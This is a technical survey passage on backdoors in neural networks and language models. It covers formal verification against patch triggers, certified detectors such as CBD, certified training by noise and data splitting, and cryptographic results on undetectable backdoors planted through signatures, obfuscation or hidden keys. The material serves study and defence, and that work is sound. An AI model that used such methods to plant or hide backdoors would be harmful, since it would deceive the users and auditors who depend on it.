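An auditor looking for backdoors needs a different property from those in the competition, one that covers every possible trigger instead of small changes to one input. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, write down such a property for image classifiers. A trigger is a small patch $S$ that replaces the pixels at a fixed position $p$. The network has a backdoor for the label $t$ if

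$$\exists\, S, p : \ \Pr_{I}\left[\, N(I_{S,p}) = t \,\right] \ge \theta.$$

Here $I_{S,p}$ is the image $I$ with the patch in place, $N$ is the classifier, and $\theta$ is the success rate at which a trigger counts as a backdoor. Proving that the network is clean requires showing that no patch at any position reaches $\theta$.

The method draws a small random set of images, typically five, and tries to prove that no single patch can make the network label all of them $t$. For each patch position, it lets the patch's pixels take any value, keeps the rest of each image fixed, and computes linear bounds on the network's outputs for each image. Because the same patch must work on every image, the constraints for all the images share the same unknown pixels. If no pixel values satisfy all the constraints, no patch at that position works on the whole set. Otherwise, a trigger might exist, and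 the method searches for one.

A statistical test extends this result to images outside the set. A patch with a 90% success rate would work on all five images in a random set with a probability of $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If such a patch existed, at most about 41% of random sets would be free of a working patch. So if the method can prove that clearly more than 41% of the sets are free, the test can reject the existence of a backdoor at this level. In one example with error rates of 1%, the test needed 188 sets for the digit 2 but only 95 for the digit 0. Since 95 is the minimum under these settings, the method must have proved all 95 sets free.

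The final result is a statistical guarantee, since it depends on the images being a representative sample, but it covers all possible patches. The experiments used patches of 3 × 3 grey pixels, which have about $5 \times 10^{21}$ possible patterns at each position, too many for any scanner to try.

Pham and Sun ran the full method on six small networks that classify handwritten digits. The largest have five hidden layers of 50 neurons, or about 50,000 parameters. At $\theta = 0.9$, the method verified three of the networks for all ten digits and a fourth for nine. Average running times for these four ranged from half an hour to eight hours.

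Backdoors that work less often were harder to rule out. At $\theta = 0.8$, about 67% of the five-image sets must be provably free instead of 41%, and many more runs reached the time limit. For a backdoor that works half the time, the required share would be 97%. This is a serious limitation, because an attacker might well be satisfied with such a backdoor.

The researchers also tried a simpler version on 51 networks, including three convolutional ones and some with up to 1,024 neurons per layer. It checked whether a single patch could work on all of the first 100 test images, excluding those the network misclassified or already gave the target label. The method ruled out such a patch for 455 of 510 combinations of network and label (89%). This is a much weaker result, because it doesn't rule out a trigger that fails on just one image.

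They then trained 45 networks on poisoned data, using a white square as the trigger. The search recovered the square from 33 of them in an average of 50 seconds. In the other 12, the attack had not worked well enough to justify a search. The method also found working triggers for two labels in an unpoisoned network. This network has backdoors by the definition above, which covers what a patch does whether or not anyone intended it. The "natural trojans" in the TrojAI report are the same phenomenon.

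The proofs do not cover triggers that vary from image to image. Pham and Sun point out that such triggers include the small, image-specific changes that attackers already use to fool classifiers, so ruling them out would be at least as hard as the standard image queries and probably much harder. They also expect the method to be inconclusive for triggers that cover the whole image, because the bounds would be too loose.

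Verifiers have improved a good deal since 2022. Pham and Sun computed their bounds without any splitting and ran everything on an ordinary processor. They say that their approach is compatible with more sophisticated verifiers, so a tool such as α,β-CROWN could perhaps extend it to larger networks. The competition hasn't yet pushed developers in this direction, since none of the benchmarks described in the 2026 report is about backdoors. (Another line of work certifies individual predictions by adding random noise, at some cost in accuracy.)

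### When ordinary behaviour looks like a backdoor

The same definition seems easy to adapt to a language model. Write $T \oplus x$ for the prompt $x$ with the string $T$ in front of it, and let $B$ be the behaviour that the trigger sets off. The model has a backdoor if

$$\exists\, T : \ \Pr_{x}\left[\, B\big(f(T \oplus x)\big) \,\right] \ge \theta.$$

Hughes, Xing and colleagues illustrate the problem with this in a post about poisoned training data on the forum LessWrong. If a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. It is following an instruction, but its behavior has the same form as a backdoored model's. If $B$ is "the answer is in Spanish", the formula is true of any competent chatbot. Requiring $B$ to be rare without the trigger wouldn't help, because most English prompts don't get Spanish answers either.

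Digit classifiers don't have this difficulty. Nine pixels in a corner should not decide which digit the network outputs, so if any patch there can do so, the network is flawed, however the flaw arose. A chatbot's prompt contains instructions as well as data, and a few words are supposed to be able to change the whole answer. A proof about a chatbot therefore needs a definition of $B$ that separates harmful changes from requested ones.

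Even a property as simple as "the output never contains the words I HATE YOU" fails, because a clean model violates it whenever a user asks it to repeat the phrase. For insecure code, an auditor could define $B$ by the warnings of a code checker such as CodeQL, which Microsoft's scanner uses. The proof would then cover only the flaws that CodeQL recognises, and a clean model might still violate the property when a student has good reason to ask for an example of insecure code.

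Triggers that switch off a model's refusals can be hard to find, even though developers broadly agree that a model shouldn't help with certain requests. Hughes and colleagues trained several hundred backdoored models, many with such a trigger, and tried to find the triggers, knowing what they did. In one test, they attached 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers to harmful requests. In most of the models, the planted single-token trigger scored highly, but so did many other tokens. A standard method for optimising prompts found only general jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's refusals), never the planted string. The best method, which also measured how each token affected the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

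A verifier would run into the same problem. Given the property "no input makes the model help with a harmful request", it could stop at the first jailbreak and correctly report a counterexample. Clean models have jailbreaks too, so they would fail along with the backdoored ones.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's objective, which seems too strong for scanners. Microsoft's scanner found triggers without being told the words they produced, and activation matching pointed to Harry Potter without any description of the hidden behaviour. Hughes and colleagues would presumably reply that a well-made backdoor leaves no such traces. Their claim is more convincing for formal verification, because a verifier can't begin until somebody writes down $P$.

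An auditor might compare two models to avoid having to define harm. VNN-LIB 2.0, the query language introduced for the 2026 competition, can express properties of more than one network, so in principle an auditor could use it to state that a fine-tuned model behaves like its well-known base model except on a listed set of inputs. The auditor would then have to trust the base model and list everything the fine-tuning was meant to change. For a model fine-tuned to be more helpful in general, that list would be about as hard to write as a definition of harm.

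## Do certified detectors and certified training close the gap?

Verifying a whole network is too slow for most public models, so some researchers have looked for guarantees that require only many ordinary test or training runs. A certified detector examines a finished model and is proven to flag certain backdoors. Certified training limits how far poisoned data can change a model's answers. A repository could use a certified detector but not certified training, because the models it receives are already trained.

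### A detector with a guarantee

In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) present what they call the first certified backdoor detector. It works on image classifiers and allows for an attacker who controls the whole training process. The auditor has the finished model and a small set of clean images, but not the training data or a clean model for the same task. The method assumes that the backdoor has one trigger and one target label.

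A practical trigger has to survive some noise, such as blurring. If a triggered picture still gets the attacker's label after small random changes to its pixels, so do most of the pictures close to it. When the trigger itself is a small change, the clean picture is near this region, so some noisy copies of the clean picture will also get the attacker's label. The detector looks for these copies.

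It takes one picture $x_k$ for each of the classifier's $K$ labels and makes 1,024 noisy copies of each. Let $p_j(x_k)$ be the share of the copies of $x_k$ that the model gives label $j$. The local dominant probability is the largest average share that any label gets:

$$s = \max_j \ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_j(x_k).$$

Suppose there are four labels, with one picture for each. If the model gives every noisy copy the same label as its original picture, each label has an average share of 0.25, and $s = 0.25$. If a backdoor instead makes the model assign label 4 to 40% of the noisy copies of each of the other three pictures, label 4 has an average share of $(0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55$.

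### Setting the threshold with clean models

To decide how high a score must be to count as suspicious, the auditor trains small-scale "shadow" models on the clean images, with the same architecture as the suspect, and computes $s$ for each. The auditor then ranks the suspect's score among theirs, an approach called conformal prediction. If a clean suspect's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of 100 shadow models, all 101 possible ranks are equally likely. CBD raises an alarm when the suspect scores higher than at least 95 of the 100. Six of the 101 ranks meet this condition, so the chance of a false alarm for a clean suspect is about 5.9%.

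That figure is an average over all the sets of shadow models an auditor might have trained. An auditor who scans many models with one set may have a higher false positive rate than average, so Xiang and colleagues also derive a probability distribution that bounds the rate for a given set. With 100 shadow models, the rate is at most about 10% with 95% probability.

The shadow models differ from real suspects because they learn from much less data. Xiang and colleagues assume that this makes their scores higher on the whole. If so, the threshold produces fewer false alarms than intended. The assumption held for the clean models they trained on all four of their datasets. It could fail on a hub, where clean models come from strangers who use many different training methods.

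A few shadow models have extremely high scores, which makes the detector flag too few models. CBD can therefore ignore the highest scores, up to 20% of all scores in the main tests. With 20 of the 100 ignored, a suspect model has to score higher than only 76 shadow models to be flagged. The detector catches more backdoors, but the theoretical limit on its average false positive rate rises to about 25%.

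### Which backdoors it is certain to catch

The guarantee depends on the size of the trigger and its resistance to noise. Size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, and $\Delta$ is the trigger's largest size on any of the $K$ pictures. For resistance, add the trigger to each picture, then add noise, and record the share of copies that get the attacker's label. The lowest of these shares is $\pi$. CBD is certain to raise an alarm if

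$$\Delta < \sigma \left( \Phi^{-1}(1 - s^*) - \Phi^{-1}(1 - \pi) \right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $s^*$ is the alarm threshold, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

For example, when $\sigma = 1$ and $s^* = 0.3$, CBD is guaranteed to detect a trigger of size up to 1.81 if the trigger works on at least 90% of the noisy copies of every picture. At 60%, the limit falls to 0.78, and at 30% there is no guarantee.

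An auditor doesn't know $\Delta$ or $\pi$ for a hidden trigger, so they can't use the formula to determine whether a particular unknown backdoor is covered. But if the model in this example passes, the auditor can conclude that no trigger has a resistance of 90% on these pictures and a size below 1.81, apart from a small sampling error in the noise test. No scanner described so far supports such a conclusion about triggers that nobody has tried.

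The limits on size are tight, though. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white square of 3 × 3 pixels on a black background changes 27 colour values by 1 each, for a size of about 5.2. So this guarantee is better suited to faint patterns than to the small, bright patches that are the standard example of a trigger.

### What CBD detected

In their main test, Xiang and colleagues trained 50 backdoored and 50 clean models for each of four datasets. The triggers were random patterns of size at most 0.75.

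| Dataset | Certain to be detected | Actually detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| Small photos, 10 labels (CIFAR-10) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Small photos, 200 labels (TinyImageNet) | 40% | 72% | 10% |

These are the best results across several noise levels and shares of ignored scores, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which settings work best. The attacks were also strong, since each had to succeed at least 90% of the time and the attacker had poisoned between 7.8% and 15.3% of the training data.

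A second test used three well-known kinds of trigger and chose the noise level by a rule based only on the shadow models. The table shows the detection rate when no shadow scores are ignored, with the share of attacks covered by the guarantee in brackets.

| Trigger | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 75% (5%) | 75% (45%) | 50% (5%) |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% (80%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (90%) |
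| Pattern blended into the picture | 80% (20%) | 80% (75%) | 45% (30%) |

CBD flagged no clean models at this setting. Neural Cleanse, an older trigger-inversion method, detected 68% of the backdoors on average but flagged 20% to 40% of the clean models. Setting CBD to ignore a fifth of the shadow scores raised its detection rate for the square trigger on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 75%, but it then flagged 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 models, which is about the rate the theory allows.

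CBD misses triggers that noise destroys. One attack, WaNet, slightly warps each picture in its own way, and Xiang and colleagues say CBD can neither detect it nor certify its detection. They argue that such attacks are easy to disable, because when they added noise to each input 1,024 times and took a majority vote, WaNet's success rate dropped quickly while accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. They hope detectors will one day catch every strong trigger and robust training will neutralise every weak one. At present, large triggers can escape both, because the guarantees of CBD and of the noise-based training described below hold only for triggers of limited size.

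A repository could run CBD on small image classifiers. Ten shadow models gave nearly the same results as 100, and an auditor can reuse them for every model with the same task and architecture. But each new task needs its own clean images and shadow models. For a hub with thousands of tasks, preparing these would probably take more work than running the scans.

### Training on noisy data

Certified training is meant to protect a different victim, an honest developer whose training data may contain poisoned examples. Most of these methods train many models and combine their predictions by vote. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) does this with randomised smoothing, a technique that other researchers had developed to protect classifiers from small changes to a single input. RAB makes many copies of the training set, adds different random noise to every image in each copy, trains one model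 per copy, and outputs the label with the most votes.

The guarantee comes from the noise. If the trigger is small compared with the noise, the noisy training sets look much the same with or without it, so its presence can shift only a limited share of the votes. Suppose the leading label has a share of at least $p_A$ and the runner-up at most $p_B$. Then the answer is the same as it would have been without the trigger in the training data, provided that

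$$\sqrt{\sum_{i} \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2^2} \ < \ \frac{\sigma}{2} \left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B) \right).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to training image $i$, and $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of the noise. The right-hand side is called the radius.

If $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of the models vote for "7" and 10% for "1", the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$. If each poisoned image carries a pattern of size 0.1, $r$ poisoned images add up to $0.1\sqrt{r}$, so the answer is safe against up to 41 of them. In practice, the auditor only sees a sample of the possible models. If 900 out of 1,000 sampled models vote for "7", the error rate of 0.1% that Weber and colleagues allow reduces the radius to about 0.56 and the number of images to 31.

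A first attempt at this idea, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, had limited success on a subset of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Weber and colleagues found that models trained on noisy pictures did badly on clean ones, so RAB also computes a fixed noise pattern from each model's file and adds it to every picture that model classifies. The table gives their results for a trigger that changes one pixel. The last two columns cover only triggered pictures that fooled an ordinarily trained model.

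| Dataset | Models trained | Accuracy on clean pictures, ordinary and RAB | Triggered pictures classified correctly | Of these, certified (share of all triggered pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.7% and 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59.9% and 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette (10 kinds of object) | 200 | 93.0% and 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

RAB reduces accuracy only slightly, but it certifies at most a quarter of the relevant images. A defence that removes unusual training examples but offers no guarantee did better on MNIST (64.3%) and ImageNette (44.7%), though worse on CIFAR-10 (31.4%).

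The test conditions were mild. The trigger size was only 0.1, and the developers fine-tuned pretrained models on 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data, about 60 and 50 images respectively. Training 1,000 models is feasible at that scale but would be impractical for a large language model. Even storing them would be difficult, since 1,000 copies of an eight-billion-parameter model take up about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

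RAB's guarantee also doesn't cover wrong labels. It compares the poisoned model with one trained on the same labels but without the trigger pattern, so both models are trained on any wrong labels the attacker added. Weber and colleagues point out that an attacker could still do damage by changing labels alone.

Larger attacks quickly exceed the certified radius. If 300 images carry a trigger of size 1, the left-hand side of the inequality is about 17, far beyond the 0.64 in the example. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gets around this by training each model on a small random sample of the data as well as adding noise. If 2% of the examples are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains only two of them on average, so hiding them takes much less noise. On an easy task with only two of the digits, RAB could certify nothing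 once more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned, while the new method still certified over 45% of the pictures at 2%. It needed 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and Rose and Oprea did not test it on anything larger.

### Splitting the training data

Developers can also get a guarantee without adding noise. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. Inserting or deleting one example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. The guarantee holds however that vote changes, so it does not depend on the attacker's trigger, its size or the poisoned labels.

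Suppose that 100 models vote on a picture, with 70 votes for "cat", 21 for "dog" and 9 for "frog". Each poisoned model can move one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore safe against $m$ insertions or deletions if

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2m + 1,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two highest vote counts. The gap here is 49, so $m = 24$.

Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 inserted examples, but only nine for CIFAR-10. Splitting the training data into more parts forces an attacker to poison more models, but it also leaves each model less data to learn from, which matters much more for photos than for digits. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* strengthens the guarantee somewhat by using each example to train several models. There may be little room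 for further improvement, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that splitting the data is already optimal to within a constant factor, assuming an unproven conjecture and the most data-efficient learning method.

The vote rule compares two training sets on the same input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the rule covers a backdoor only if we also assume that the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. This assumption is usually reasonable, but the "natural trojans" found in the TrojAI programme are exceptions.

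None of this protects users from a dishonest uploader, who can skip the defence. A repository can't apply it afterwards either, because it would have to retrain the model on data it usually doesn't have.

### How far the guarantees reach into language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends data splitting to models that write text. Each model votes on the next token, and the winning token becomes part of the text that all of them continue.

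Ordinary vote counting is too strict here, because most changes of wording are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also calculate how many training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful output. In the example above, 25 poisoned models can turn "cat" into "dog", but "frog" needs 31 because it starts with fewer votes. The developer has to list the harmful outputs first, which still requires defining harm, though on a smaller scale.

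The method could certify an AI agent's choice of software tools when an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences, it could certify that the first eight tokens of an answer would not change. In tests with real backdoor attacks, voting among the models reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. These are the most direct guarantees for generated text so far, but they require a lot of computation because every model has to run for every token. Training only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantee. If all the models start from the same pretrained model, a backdoor already in it would reach all of them.

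A user who downloads a model needs protection against that kind of backdoor. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for people who fine-tune a downloaded language model to classify text. The user adds noise to some of the weights during fine-tuning and then makes 20 noisy copies of the result. For each text, the method searches for passages that strongly affect the model's output and might contain a trigger. The copies then vote on the text's class, using versions with those passages randomly altered.

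He and colleagues report that, on average, 29% to 37% of a text's tokens could be changed without affecting the answer, depending on the dataset. However, the proof rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the noisy copies agree with a model that was never poisoned whenever the text has no trigger, that the search has found the trigger, and that the alterations destroy the trigger nearly every time. Even if all 20 copies agree, the method can only conclude with 95% confidence that the true share of votes is above 86%. This share must stay above 50% after subtracting the chance that part of the trigger survives, so that chance must be below 36%. For a five-token trigger, each token must therefore be altered at least 91% of the time.

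The attack results suggest that these assumptions often fail. The strongest attack still succeeded 37% to 45% of the time on BERT, an older and smaller language model, and 24% to 27% of the time on LLaMA3-8B. The defence did better than the others in the comparison, but the average of 29% to 37% does not mean that it protects against every trigger of that length.

Certified detection has made less progress. CBD doesn't seem to have a counterpart for language models that generate text. Its score would be hard to adapt because it requires a short list of labels to average over and noise that can be made arbitrarily small, and generated text has neither.

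Researchers have calibrated detectors for language models on clean data, but mostly to decide whether a single input is suspicious. For example, *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) asks a text classifier to explain its answers and compares each explanation with those for clean texts that got the same label. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets its threshold using 50 clean prompts and a target false positive rate of 5%. The general theory guarantees little more than this target rate. *RPP* (2026), which looks for poisoned samples, bounds the false positive rate by $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$ for a target rate $\alpha$ and $n$ clean examples, which is about 7% for a 5% target and 50 examples.

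Such a bound does not cover how many backdoors the detector misses, because clean examples contain no information about them. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) does bound the share of poisoned samples that a detector misses in data that pairs images with text. Its bound requires a reference set of samples that are probably poisoned, which an auditor facing a new backdoor in a public model does not have. It also assumes that new poisoned samples resemble those in the set.

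## Could any detector find every backdoor?

CBD misses triggers that noise destroys, and Microsoft's scanner misses triggers that the model doesn't leak. Better engineering might reduce both kinds of miss, but cryptographers have proved that for some families of models, no detector can eliminate these misses, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they appear.

### What "undetectable" means

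Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the definition that later work builds on. It compares two ways of producing a model. An honest trainer follows some training procedure and gets a model $h$. An attacker follows a different procedure and gets a model $\tilde h$ plus a secret key, which lets its holder alter any input slightly so that the model gives the answer the holder wants. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector $D$ satisfies

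$$\left| \Pr[D(\tilde h) = \text{flag}] - \Pr[D(h) = \text{flag}] \right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is too small to matter in practice. An efficient detector is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, so it can't try every possible key.

The first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false positive rate. A detector that flags 1% of clean models therefore flags barely more than 1% of backdoored ones, so it works about as well as flagging models at random.

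The definition has a black-box version, in which the detector has access only to the model's outputs, and a white-box version, in which it also has access to every weight. The white-box results matter more for public repositories.

Both versions are defined relative to a particular honest training procedure. A backdoored model may be indistinguishable from honest models of one unusual type and still look unusual compared with the other models on a hub.

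### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a key and charges customers to tell them which digits of their application to change so that the bank approves the loan. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but these will almost never include an altered one.

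Their first result uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from a particular sender. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can make a valid one. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and takes over the output when part of the input is a valid signature. This works for any classifier and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These are called one-way functions, and nearly all of modern cryptography relies on their existence.

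The guarantee holds only for black-box access, because the construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. Even with the weights, though, nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. An auditor might therefore notice the signature check, but trigger inversion would fail to recover a working trigger.

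Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves completely unchanged. (A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably notice that nothing happened.)

Their second result is white-box but covers far fewer models, only networks with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a regularity in them that the key exploits. Proof that the firm ran the right training program would therefore not expose the attack unless it also covered the source of the random numbers. For one type of network, the result depends on the assumption that certain problems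 about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Many encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on similar assumptions.

This backdoor's key is added to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor too. The backdoor may also give the attacker little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the model) that are stronger than those the key provides.

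*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to a much wider range of training methods. The result assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, rewriting them so that they behave the same but are very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or private training data. The result needs a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

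With this tool, an attacker can backdoor any neural network that goes through the obfuscation step, and seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help anyone else produce new ones. A prompt has no unimportant digits to change, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues also need a steganographic function, which hides information in ordinary-looking text.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues say this kind of obfuscation is far from practical. Legitimate models on today's hubs are not obfuscated in this way, so an obfuscated model would stand out, and a hub could refuse it without knowing whether it had a backdoor.

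### A backdoor that unlimited computing power cannot reliably find

The results so far allow a detector with unlimited time to succeed. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues presented a backdoor for which even that isn't enough. Their measure is the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models:

$$d_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2} \int \left| \rho_1(w) - \rho_0(w) \right| dw.$$

Here $\rho_0(w)$ and $\rho_1(w)$ describe how likely the honest and the backdoored procedure are to produce the weights $w$. No test, however long it runs, can have a detection rate more than $d_{\text{TV}}$ above its false positive rate.

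The distance is small but not negligible. If the network's first layer compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, the distance is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers into a thousand gives about 0.03. A quick test comes close to this limit by summing the squares of the first layer's weights, which are on average very slightly smaller in backdoored models. At a distance of 0.03, an auditor would need several thousand models from the same dishonest trainer to see the pattern clearly, and would learn almost nothing about any single model.

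The models must meet three conditions. The first layer must compress the input with weights that are drawn at random from a normal distribution and stay fixed during training. The later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink the difference between two inputs. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values in a picture.

The backdoor also does something different from those in earlier sections. It lets the attacker take any input $x$ and find another input $x'$ that differs from it substantially but has almost the same output:

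$$\lVert M(x') - M(x) \rVert \le \delta.$$

Such a pair is called a collision. An attacker might use one to get an altered picture past a system meant to detect the change, but this is a much weaker attack than making a chatbot write insecure code on command.

In an experiment with a single layer that compressed 100 numbers into 10, the hidden key gave a difference of $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$. The best of three search methods run without the key got 0.03, about 200 million times as large. The theorem doesn't cover a key this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues say that a test with unlimited time could distinguish such a layer from one without a hidden key, but they think it plausible that no efficient test could.

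They also trained a small network on pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using the network's output was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for linear models, so networks that meet the conditions can learn something useful. But the first layer compressed 784 numbers into 256, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that this particular backdoor is hidden, and they left the exact distance for later work.

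| Result | What the auditor sees | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights | Lattice problems, or for some networks a problem about graphs, are hard |
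| Kalavasis and colleagues | All weights | Any network that its developer obfuscates; some language models | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for stopping outsiders from finding collisions |

### What this means for proofs of robustness

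Undetectable backdoors also limit formal verification. Suppose a sound and efficient certifier $C$ accepts a model only if no small change to an input can alter the model's answer. In a backdoored model, the key holder can change the answer for any input, so $C$ must reject it. If $C$ often accepted honest models, it would tell the two kinds apart, which is impossible. Formally,

$$\Pr[C(h) = \text{accept}] \ \le \ \Pr[C(\tilde h) = \text{accept}] + \epsilon \ = \ \epsilon.$$

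The certifier must therefore reject almost every honest model in the family, even if they are robust. The same argument applies to a certificate for a single input if the certificate's radius covers the attacker's change.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this argument covers any robust training method anyone may invent. It is about typical honest models, whereas the 3-SAT networks in the verification competition show only that some specially built networks are hard to verify.

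How much undetectable backdoors limit an auditor depends on the family of models. With obfuscated models, the honest version can be perfectly robust, but an efficient certifier still can't confirm it. With fixed random features, the honest models are probably not robust. If an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples in the backdoored models, the same search must work on the honest ones, because otherwise it would distinguish the two. In that case, a certifier would be right to reject the honest models, since they aren't robust either.

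The honest models of Bogdanov and colleagues also contain collisions that nobody can efficiently find, so a sound certifier could never declare them free of collisions. A user wants to know whether somebody already holds a key, but no analysis of the weights can reliably determine this, because an honest trainer could have produced almost exactly the same network by chance.

This is consistent with the thousands of proofs produced by α,β-CROWN and its competitors. Those verifiers have mostly been tested on other types of network, and branch and bound can take exponential time, so it isn't an efficient algorithm in the sense used here.

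### Can an attacker plant such a backdoor with poisoned data?

All four results assume an attacker with more power than one who can only add bad examples to a training set. Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) that this weaker attacker can't create the same imbalance between the person who knows the trigger rule and everyone else.

The rule $V$ gives $V(x) = 1$ if the input $x$ is a trigger and $V(x) = 0$ if it isn't. In Kaneko's setting, $V$ affects training only through labels. The attacker collects a sample $S$ of inputs, labels each as trigger or non-trigger, and trains the model to give the malicious answer to the triggers and normal answers to the rest. Nothing else in the training procedure, including the random numbers, may depend on $V$.

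The proof takes only a few steps. After training, anyone can check whether the backdoor fires on a given input. Let $h_S(x) = 1$ if it fires on $x$ and $h_S(x) = 0$ if it doesn't. If the backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, then

$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \ = \ \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x) = 1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x) = 0] \ \le \ \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

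A backdoor that fires on 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs is a copy of the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, and it is wrong at most 5% of the time. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a way of learning the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure to get an equally good copy. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, the attacker's training can't install it.

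A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the model's input, a defender who sees the whole input can read it. Otherwise, the key can have affected the weights only through the labels, and the same proof applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the products and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. A later experiment used three published attacks on language models. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's copy separated new triggers from other inputs when the training data contained 10,000 triggers, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

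| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret combination of all 16 numbers | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the secret combination, the attacker's models still scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples. They had memorised many of the triggers without learning the rule, so the backdoor didn't respond reliably to new ones. The defender used a different procedure, training the same base models to answer "yes" or "no", so the close match suggests that the result doesn't depend on copying the attacker's method exactly.

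Another experiment varied the difficulty of the rule by requiring between one and ten particular strings to appear together. The attacker and defender needed similar numbers of examples to get below a 5% error rate, and the attacker never needed more than the defender.

The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. Kaneko states explicitly that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor. An auditor of an unknown model normally has no triggers, and one who had thousands would already know that the model was backdoored. The result is more useful after an incident, when a company has collected examples of an attack and wants a filter to catch new ones.

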